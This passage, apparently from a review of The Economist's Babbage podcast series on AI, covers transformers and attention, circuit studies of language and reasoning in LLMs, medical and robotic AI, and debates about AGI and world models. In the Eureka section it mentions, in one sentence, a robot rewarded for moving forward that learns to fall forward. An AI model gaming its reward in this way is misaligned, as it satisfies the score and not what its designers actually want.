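Earlier translation programs read a sentence one word at a time and carried forward a running summary, in which distant words tended to fade. Attention let a program look back at any position, as *The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation* (2022) explains. Bengio, who also appeared in this part, was one of its inventors. The university slides *Attention & Transformers* trace it to a 2014 paper by Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio. Three years later, *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) dropped the running summary. Its network, the transformer, used attention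 alone to connect words, and nearly all LLMs descend from it.

Consider the unfinished sentence "The soup was hot, so Maria let it". To continue it well, a model needs to connect "it" with "soup". For every word, a transformer computes three lists of numbers: a query, which represents the information the word needs, a key, which represents the information it offers, and a value, which holds the information itself. The model compares the query for "it" with the keys of the words before it, and a close match gives a high score. A function called softmax converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. The model then mixes the values in those proportions. In mathematical notation:

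Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and dₖ is the length of each key. Dividing by √dₖ keeps the scores from growing too large. If "soup" scored 2 and "Maria" scored 0 after this division, and no other words counted, softmax would give "soup" a share of 0.88 and "Maria" 0.12. The model's new representation of "it" would consist mostly of information about soup, which would make "cool" a likely next word.

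A transformer does this many times in parallel, and different "attention heads" can pick up different relationships, such as grammar or meaning. During training it can also process all the words of a passage at once, which suits graphics chips. Vaswani and colleagues trained a model on eight of these chips for only three and a half days, and it set a single-model record for translating English into French. Why transformers have stayed dominant is still debated, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformers*.

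### Ajemian on comparison

Ajemian returned in part four and summarised current AI bluntly. Whether it recognises objects or produces text, he said, it is essentially "comparing something it's seen before to something it's seeing now", as MIT News quotes him. This is a fair account of where a model's abilities come from, because training data shape every weight. But a trained LLM has only its weights and does not search through old examples for a match. Researchers have begun to work out what those weights compute.

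An invented word is a simple test because a model cannot have seen it before. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) gave five LLMs sentences about one "trult" and then two, and the models were good at supplying "trults". The models had seen countless other nouns take an "s", as Ajemian could point out, but "comparing" then means applying a general pattern to new material, which is much of what people mean by knowing a rule.

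Arithmetic provides stronger evidence. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, looked for the circuits that five LLMs used for different tasks. A circuit is a small part of a network that can perform a task by itself. To find one, they ran a model on pairs of similar inputs with different correct answers and estimated how much each internal connection contributed to the difference. The models used similar circuits to solve "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three", but they used different circuits to solve an expression and to spell it out in words. Their processing depended more on the task than on how the input looked.

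This rules out simple matching of surface text, but it doesn't mean that LLMs do arithmetic the way textbooks teach it. Kisako and colleagues cite other research that found models often rely on rules of thumb instead of a reliable general procedure. Ajemian's summary is more accurate for a model that works that way.

### Mahowald on language and thought

Mahowald and colleagues distinguish two abilities that people usually encounter together. Formal competence is command of a language's words and grammar. Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world, which also requires reasoning, knowledge and social understanding. They warn against the fallacy that anything good at language must be good at thought.

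Their argument starts with a network of brain areas, usually in the left hemisphere, that responds when people read or hear sentences but not when they do arithmetic or follow computer code. Some people with global aphasia, who have lost almost all language after brain damage, can still play chess and solve arithmetic problems. They argued that LLMs had nearly mastered formal competence in English, but that their functional competence was patchy. In their view, next-word prediction was enough for grammar but not necessarily for thought, and a model that used language as people do might need separate machinery for each.

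Researchers can now check whether LLMs have such machinery. Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for five formal tasks, such as making verbs agree with nouns, and five functional ones, such as naming a country's capital. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median overlap between two formal circuits was 0.15, hardly more than the 0.11 between a formal and a functional one. This was evidence against a single language network like the brain's. But a circuit for one formal task performed other formal tasks better than functional ones, which suggested some separation between the two kinds.

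Larger models gave a clearer result. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) tested six LLMs with between 24bn and 123bn parameters on 46 tasks in language and in formal, physical and social reasoning. For each task, the researchers identified the most important 0.1% of neurons. On average, tasks in the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons, and tasks in different domains shared 3.0%. The researchers then replaced the activity of the important neurons with the activity they would have had for a problem with a different answer. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5% on tasks in other domains.

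The errors resembled those of brain-damaged patients. Disrupting the models' language neurons caused grammatical mistakes but left their reasoning mostly correct. Disrupting the neurons for physical reasoning led the models to write well-formed sentences that reached wrong conclusions. This is good support for Mahowald's warning, because the models could still write fluently when their reasoning failed.

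Evelina Fedorenko, a neuroscientist at MIT, co-wrote both Mahowald's paper and this test of it, so independent evidence is valuable. Kisako and colleagues, working independently, also found largely separate circuits for language and arithmetic. The exact figures are less certain. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports an attempt to locate neurons for particular languages in 17 models. Disrupting the "Chinese" neurons reliably hurt Chinese more than English, but in 12 models the extra harm to English from disrupting the "English" neurons was indistinguishable from zero. This imbalance reversed under another measure of a neuron's importance.

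The distinction has held up better than the conclusion about LLMs that accompanied it. The models that Han and colleagues tested had separate machinery for reasoning, and they averaged 85% on language tasks and 81% on physical reasoning, their weakest domain.

### Explaining AI through the brain

The series drew on neuroscience from the first episode to the last. Glaser appeared in three of the four parts, and part four included Greta Tuckute, an MIT graduate student who compares language models with the brain's language areas. This was a sound choice for the early history, because McCulloch and Pitts started from the brain, and a listener who knows that connections between neurons vary in strength can readily see learning as a change in those strengths. Mahowald's distinction would also be hard to explain, and harder to believe, without the patients with aphasia.

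The comparison is also useful to neuroscientists. One theory holds that the brain, which uses about a fifth of the body's energy, has specialised areas because they save energy. LLMs aren't trained to save energy, yet the models that Han and colleagues studied developed specialised neurons. Saving energy therefore can't be necessary for specialisation.

The analogy with the brain becomes less helpful as the story approaches the present. A living neuron sends pulses over time and responds to many chemicals, while an artificial one is a simple calculation. Backpropagation sends precise error signals backwards through the whole network, and neuroscientists have not shown that the brain does anything equivalent. A large model trains on trillions of words, far more than the millions from which a child learns to talk. "Attention" in a transformer is a weighted average and implies no awareness or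 effort. Engineers also had reasons unrelated to the brain for adopting graphics chips and transformers, so the analogy leaves out much of why AI improved so quickly after 2012.

*The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) argues that separate mechanisms for language and thought in adults do not show that the two develop separately in children. A person with aphasia may have acquired some skills with the help of language before losing it. The likeness that Han and colleagues found between LLMs and brains calls for similar caution. They compare it to the wings of birds and bats, which evolved independently to meet the same need. Those wings have very different structures, and an LLM and a brain could likewise divide up their work in the same way but do each part differently.

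## Medicine, robots and the meaning of AGI, May to September 2024

After explaining how engineers had built generative AI, *Babbage* moved on to what people could do with it. Jha hosted two episodes on medicine in May 2024 and one on robots in June. In September he devoted two episodes to AGI, about which the programme had asked Gary Marcus a single question in 2023.

### Medicine

"DrGPT will see you now", released on 22 May, was about how patients would benefit from the technology behind ChatGPT. The Economist wrote in the episode notes that bigger models could improve access to services, help doctors spot diseases faster and transform medical research.

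Two of the guests, Gerald Lip of NHS Grampian and Peter Kecskemethy of Kheiron Medical, had worked on a trial of Mia, Kheiron's software for reading mammograms. Lip led the trial in Aberdeen. The BBC had reported in March that Mia flagged 11 cancers that doctors had missed among more than 10,000 women. This is good evidence from real patients, but it is weak support for a medical chatbot because Mia is an image classifier built for one task. Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, so it takes years of follow-up to learn whether the extra detections save lives.

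Ehud Reiter, a computer scientist at the University of Aberdeen, had urged caution two weeks earlier in a response to The Economist's survey of AI in health care. Reiter (2024) cited Tim Bickmore, who had worked for 20 years on apps that encourage healthy behaviour. Bickmore had found it very difficult to show a long-term effect, because people changed their habits at first and then returned to the old ones. Reiter's own early software wrote personalised letters to smokers, which worked no better than a standard letter in a clinical trial. His group was now working on explaining complex information to patients, and he expected even a successful system to take years to reach wide use. Encouraging healthy behaviour and explaining information are much closer to what a chatbot does than reading mammograms is, and the evidence that software helps with them was poorer.

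The second part, *AI and health part two*, almost certainly came out on 29 May, the date encoded in its web identifier. According to The Economist's notes, it was about understanding and treating disease "in completely new ways". The guests included Regina Barzilay, a computer scientist at MIT. MIT News quoted Jha as saying that Barzilay wanted to "overcome those challenges that are standing in the way" of making AI useful in health care. She wanted researchers to work on problems "for which human experts were unable to find a way forward".

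Community Jameel's *AI and health part two* names two models from Barzilay's team, Mirai and Sybil. Community Jameel is a charity that supports Barzilay's clinic, so it is not a neutral source. Mirai uses a mammogram to estimate a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next five years, and Sybil uses a chest scan to estimate the risk of lung cancer over six. The team trained them on old scans paired with what later happened to each patient. A model that learns from outcomes instead of radiologists' readings isn't limited to what radiologists notice and can find signs that nobody has described, which fits Barzilay's argument well. A doctor still has to decide what to do about a high score in a patient with no visible tumour, and only trials can show whether extra scans for such patients do more good than harm.

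### Robots, laboratories and voices

In the notes to The Economist's *AI meets reality*, the robotics episode of 12 June, the programme credited LLMs with giving machines "a dramatic brain upgrade" after years of slow progress. The outside guests were Dinesh Jayaraman, Arjun Krishna and Jason Ma, all from the University of Pennsylvania.

*Eureka* (2023), a paper Ma and Jayaraman wrote with colleagues, is a good example of what the upgrade could involve. A robot that learns by trial and error needs a reward function, which is code that scores its attempts. This is hard to write because a robot that earns points for moving forward may learn to fall forward. The researchers had GPT-4 write several reward functions, trained a simulated robot with each, and gave GPT-4 the results so that it could improve the best one. GPT-4's reward functions beat those of human experts on 83% of the tasks. GPT-4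 was doing work that an engineer would normally do, while a much smaller network controlled the robot's limbs. Other researchers were using LLMs to plan a robot's actions, which is closer to what "brain upgrade" suggests.

The main obstacle was a shortage of training data. Scientific American later explained that training on millions of poems and blogs does not teach a machine to make a bed. People can steer robotic arms by hand to record good examples, but this is slow. Simulated practice is thousands of times faster but less realistic. In late 2025, when Jha recorded an episode with the head of Boston Dynamics and the head of technology at Amazon Robotics, The Economist wrote that a society transformed by robots "still feels like a distant prospect". Both guests, who worked for companies that build robots, thought it was closer than listeners would expect.

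In the notes to The Economist's *AI for science* episode, from 20 November 2024, the programme judged that AI's most transformational effect would probably be to make science faster. Jha interviewed Demis Hassabis and James Manyika of Google. Jennifer Doudna, a biochemist, described how AI was already helping in her laboratories. Her evidence is more useful than theirs because she was using the technology rather than selling it.

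The episode of 18 December was about speech. According to the notes to The Economist's *OK computer*, computerised voices had moved "light-years ahead" of assistants such as Alexa and Siri. People could hold a conversation with ChatGPT, clone their own voice or have AI presenters discuss any document. Listeners could check these claims by trying the products. The outside guests all worked for companies in the business (Unbabel, ElevenLabs and Google). The notes mention no risks, although a cloned voice is an obvious tool for fraud. In its own announcement of the episode, however, ElevenLabs wrote that audio AI "needs safeguards".

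### What AGI means

The Economist released the first AGI episode, *AGI, part one*, on 4 September 2024. In the episode notes, it called AGI one of the biggest "buzzwords" in AI and asked how useful the concept was for understanding progress. The notes do not summarise the guests' answers, so the positions below come from what they wrote and said elsewhere.

Melanie Mitchell was the sceptic about the term. Six months earlier, she had written in *Science* that AI researchers disagreed about whether AGI "means anything coherent at all" (Mitchell, 2024, *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*). Companies and governments were still basing important decisions on what they expected from it. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Hassabis describes it as able to do any cognitive task that people can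 do. A machine that could do every office job but could not clean a hotel room would meet Hassabis's description, and might meet OpenAI's definition, depending on how much economically valuable work is physical.

Mitchell also objected on factual grounds that many people who study human and animal minds doubt that anyone can separate thinking from the body and emotions and reproduce it in a machine that has neither. In *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, a later conversation published by CITP, a Princeton research centre, Mitchell identified gaps in metacognition, the awareness of how likely one's own statements are to be true, and in episodic memory, the memory of one's own experiences. Mitchell allowed that a system with access to a lasting record would not start every conversation afresh, and many chatbots now have such a record.

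Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a senior technologist at Google, had taken the opposite view in October 2023, in an essay with Peter Norvig called "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here". Earlier AI systems had each done one thing, such as playing chess, while LLMs could discuss almost any topic in many languages and attempt new tasks from instructions alone. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared them to ENIAC, a 1945 machine that historians count as the first general-purpose electronic computer even though later ones were far better. But ENIAC was general in a precise sense, since it could carry out any computation given enough time and memory, and nobody has an equally precise test for general intelligence.

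Susan Schneider, a philosopher at Florida Atlantic University, had written mostly about consciousness. In "Artificial You" (2019) she argued that intelligence can exist without consciousness, so a machine might match every human ability and feel nothing. She and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner proposed a test for consciousness in which researchers would keep a machine from learning what people say about inner experience, then see whether it could grasp ideas such as a mind surviving the death of its body. Ordinary LLMs cannot take the test in this form because their training text is full of such ideas.

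Much of the disagreement between Mitchell and Agüera y Arcas is about what "AGI" means. They could accept the same results for GPT-4 and still disagree about whether it was AGI, because Agüera y Arcas counts breadth as enough. Their disagreement about whether intelligence needs a body is factual. According to the Poggio Lab, which interviewed him at MIT, Agüera y Arcas holds that intelligence does not depend on the material that produces it. If a system without a body matched people at every mental task, the doubts that Mitchell reported would be wrong.

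Agüera y Arcas returned to the programme in November 2025. The Economist's notes for that episode, *Blaise Agüera y Arcas*, describe his "provocative" suggestion that intelligence and life are both products of computation. In a March 2026 podcast, *The Next Leap for Intelligence*, he repeated that general intelligence had arrived.

### Whether LLMs are the right technology

A week later, on 11 September, The Economist's *AGI, part two* (2024) covered how to make AI reason better and understand the world, and whether LLMs were, in the words of the episode notes, "the right type of technology to pursue". The notes again give the guests' names but not their answers.

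Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, had discussed the subject several years earlier, before ChatGPT, in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Steven Pinker*. He said that "sheer size" would not give a neural network structure and knowledge. But he did not rule out AGI. He saw no obstacle in principle to a silicon system that did what a brain does, if it was "suitably engineered", since natural selection had done something like engineering on human brains. His view is compatible with today's systems, which combine size with a great deal of engineering.

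In the Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021), Marcus made a more specific proposal, to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. He distinguished bottom-up knowledge, which comes from correlations in data, from top-down knowledge of what things exist and what they can do. GPT-3 was good at the first kind, but people use both whenever they perceive something, and Marcus wanted AI to do the same.

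An experiment from Marcus's early research shows why he thought rules were necessary. He trained a simple network to copy binary numbers, but showed it only even ones, which all end in 0. People who see 1010 copied as 1010 assume that 1111 will be copied as 1111, but the network gave 1110 because it had never been trained to produce a 1 in the last position. A program with the rule "copy every digit" cannot make this mistake. Modern LLMs are far larger and differently built, and they can copy odd numbers. Marcus asks whether they have learned such rules in general or have merely seen enough examples to hide the gaps.

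Yoshua Bengio was less doubtful about what AI could become. Four months after the episode he joined a panel at Davos whose members agreed at the outset not to spend time defining AGI. According to Digital Watch's *The Dawn of Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), he and Andrew Ng, another AI researcher, agreed that AI could surpass human intelligence but differed on how far and how soon. Bengio has since founded LawZero, a non-profit described in Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence*, to develop what he calls "scientist AI". This system would explain the world and estimate how likely claims are to be true, without pursuing goals of its own. Like Marcus, who thought LLMs would fall short, Bengio wanted a new design, but mainly because he feared that existing methods would succeed and produce machines nobody could control.

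### How the doubts have fared

OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, the day after the second episode. The model worked through a problem at length before answering. Jha interviewed Marcus again on 15 January 2025. In its notes to the episode, *Gary Marcus*, The Economist acknowledged progress in reasoning, reliability and truthfulness, but also reported the sceptics' view that the flaws of LLMs would "fundamentally restrict" AI.

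In July 2025 Google DeepMind announced that a version of its Gemini model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. The contest's graders gave it 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Gemini wrote its proofs in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit.

Gemini could not simply have copied these proofs from its training text, because the organisers set new problems every year. A long proof also fails if one necessary step is wrong, so plausible-sounding text would not have been enough. The strong claim that systems built on LLMs cannot reason is no longer tenable.

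Marcus's narrower claim has held up better. At the World Science Festival he argued that scaling alone had failed and that companies were rescuing LLMs with "gadgets" from classical AI, such as loops, conditionals and Python interpreters. He made the same point about Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, in Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*. DeepMind's 2024 Olympiad entry, which reached the silver-medal standard, supports him because its program AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a symbolic language in which a computer checks every step. But the version of Gemini that reached the gold-medal standard a year later worked in ordinary language, without a proof checker.

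Marcus also told Antithesis that AGI would need breakthroughs in building world models, reasoning about time and space, and extracting structure from raw data, and that these would take at least a decade. His complaint about reliability is harder to settle than the one about reasoning, because a checker can catch every false step in mathematics, but no such checker exists for most questions people ask a chatbot.

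### Hinton, LeCun and the physical world

Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning (Manyika, *Learning Abstractions*, 2026). All three have been guests on *Babbage*, and Hinton and LeCun disagree about what the technology they developed can understand.

Jha's interview with Hinton came out on 12 March 2025, according to a dated episode list. In the episode notes, The Economist said Hinton believes that neural networks can think, reason and understand the world, and could eventually do so better than brains. Hinton had told WNYC Studios that large models are much more like people than like computer programs. He usually argues that a model has far fewer connections than there are facts in its training text, so it has to compress them by finding what different facts have in common. He likes to say that GPT-4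 could explain why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. Both are chain reactions, because heat in a compost heap speeds up the rotting that produces more heat. Critics can answer that someone may have written this comparison down before, though that answer is weaker for new Olympiad problems.

LeCun had his own interview on 5 February 2025 and returned for The Economist's *Can “world models” fix AI’s blind spots?*, which almost certainly came out on 11 February 2026, the date in its artwork's file name. The programme wrote in the episode notes that LLMs had an "undeniable blind spot", an incomplete understanding of physical reality. "Undeniable" seems too strong given Hinton's view, which the programme had reported eleven months earlier. All three outside guests also worked for organisations building world models: LeCun's company AMI Labs, Google DeepMind and Runway AI.

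A world model is an internal representation of the world that a system can use to predict the results of its actions. Quanta Magazine describes a dispute over whether LLMs already have one. Hinton and others think they do, while some evidence suggests they have "bags of heuristics", rules of thumb that don't form a consistent whole. Keyon Vafa and colleagues found a clear example of this in 2024, when they trained a model on New York taxi routes. It gave almost perfect directions, but its accuracy fell to 67% when they closed 1% of the streets, although a driver with an accurate map could have taken other roads. The map implied by the model's answers included streets that don't exist.

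LeCun's argument starts from the claim, in a post quoted by Scientific American, that a four-year-old has seen 50 times more data than the biggest LLMs. He assumed 16,000 waking hours and about 2m nerve fibres from the eyes, each carrying ten bytes a second, which comes to roughly 10¹⁵ bytes. An LLM's training data, at 10trn tokens of two bytes each, comes to 2 × 10¹³ bytes. The figures are reasonable, but the amount of raw data cannot be the whole explanation, because most of what reaches the eyes repeats what was there a moment before, and children born blind learn to reason with far less.

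LeCun's alternative predicts in "abstract representation", according to The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025). A model that predicts every pixel of a video has to predict how each leaf on a tree will move. LeCun's system would leave out the leaves and predict that a car in front of the tree will turn. A robot could then compare the likely results of several actions before choosing one. Google's Project Genie, which the episode also covered, instead generates worlds that users can see and move through.

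In that podcast, LeCun said that trying to reach superintelligence by training LLMs further is "just never going to work." He was equally firm with Gamble in *AI for the Real World*, though he accepted that LLMs were useful and had a market. Success at the Olympiad does not directly refute his view, because he considers the hardest problem to be matching the intelligence of a dog, which does not require mathematics.

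The physical-reasoning tasks that Han and colleagues set for LLMs come closer. The models did well on them, which is some evidence that they have a grasp of physical reality, but a correct written answer about an object does not show that a system could physically handle it.
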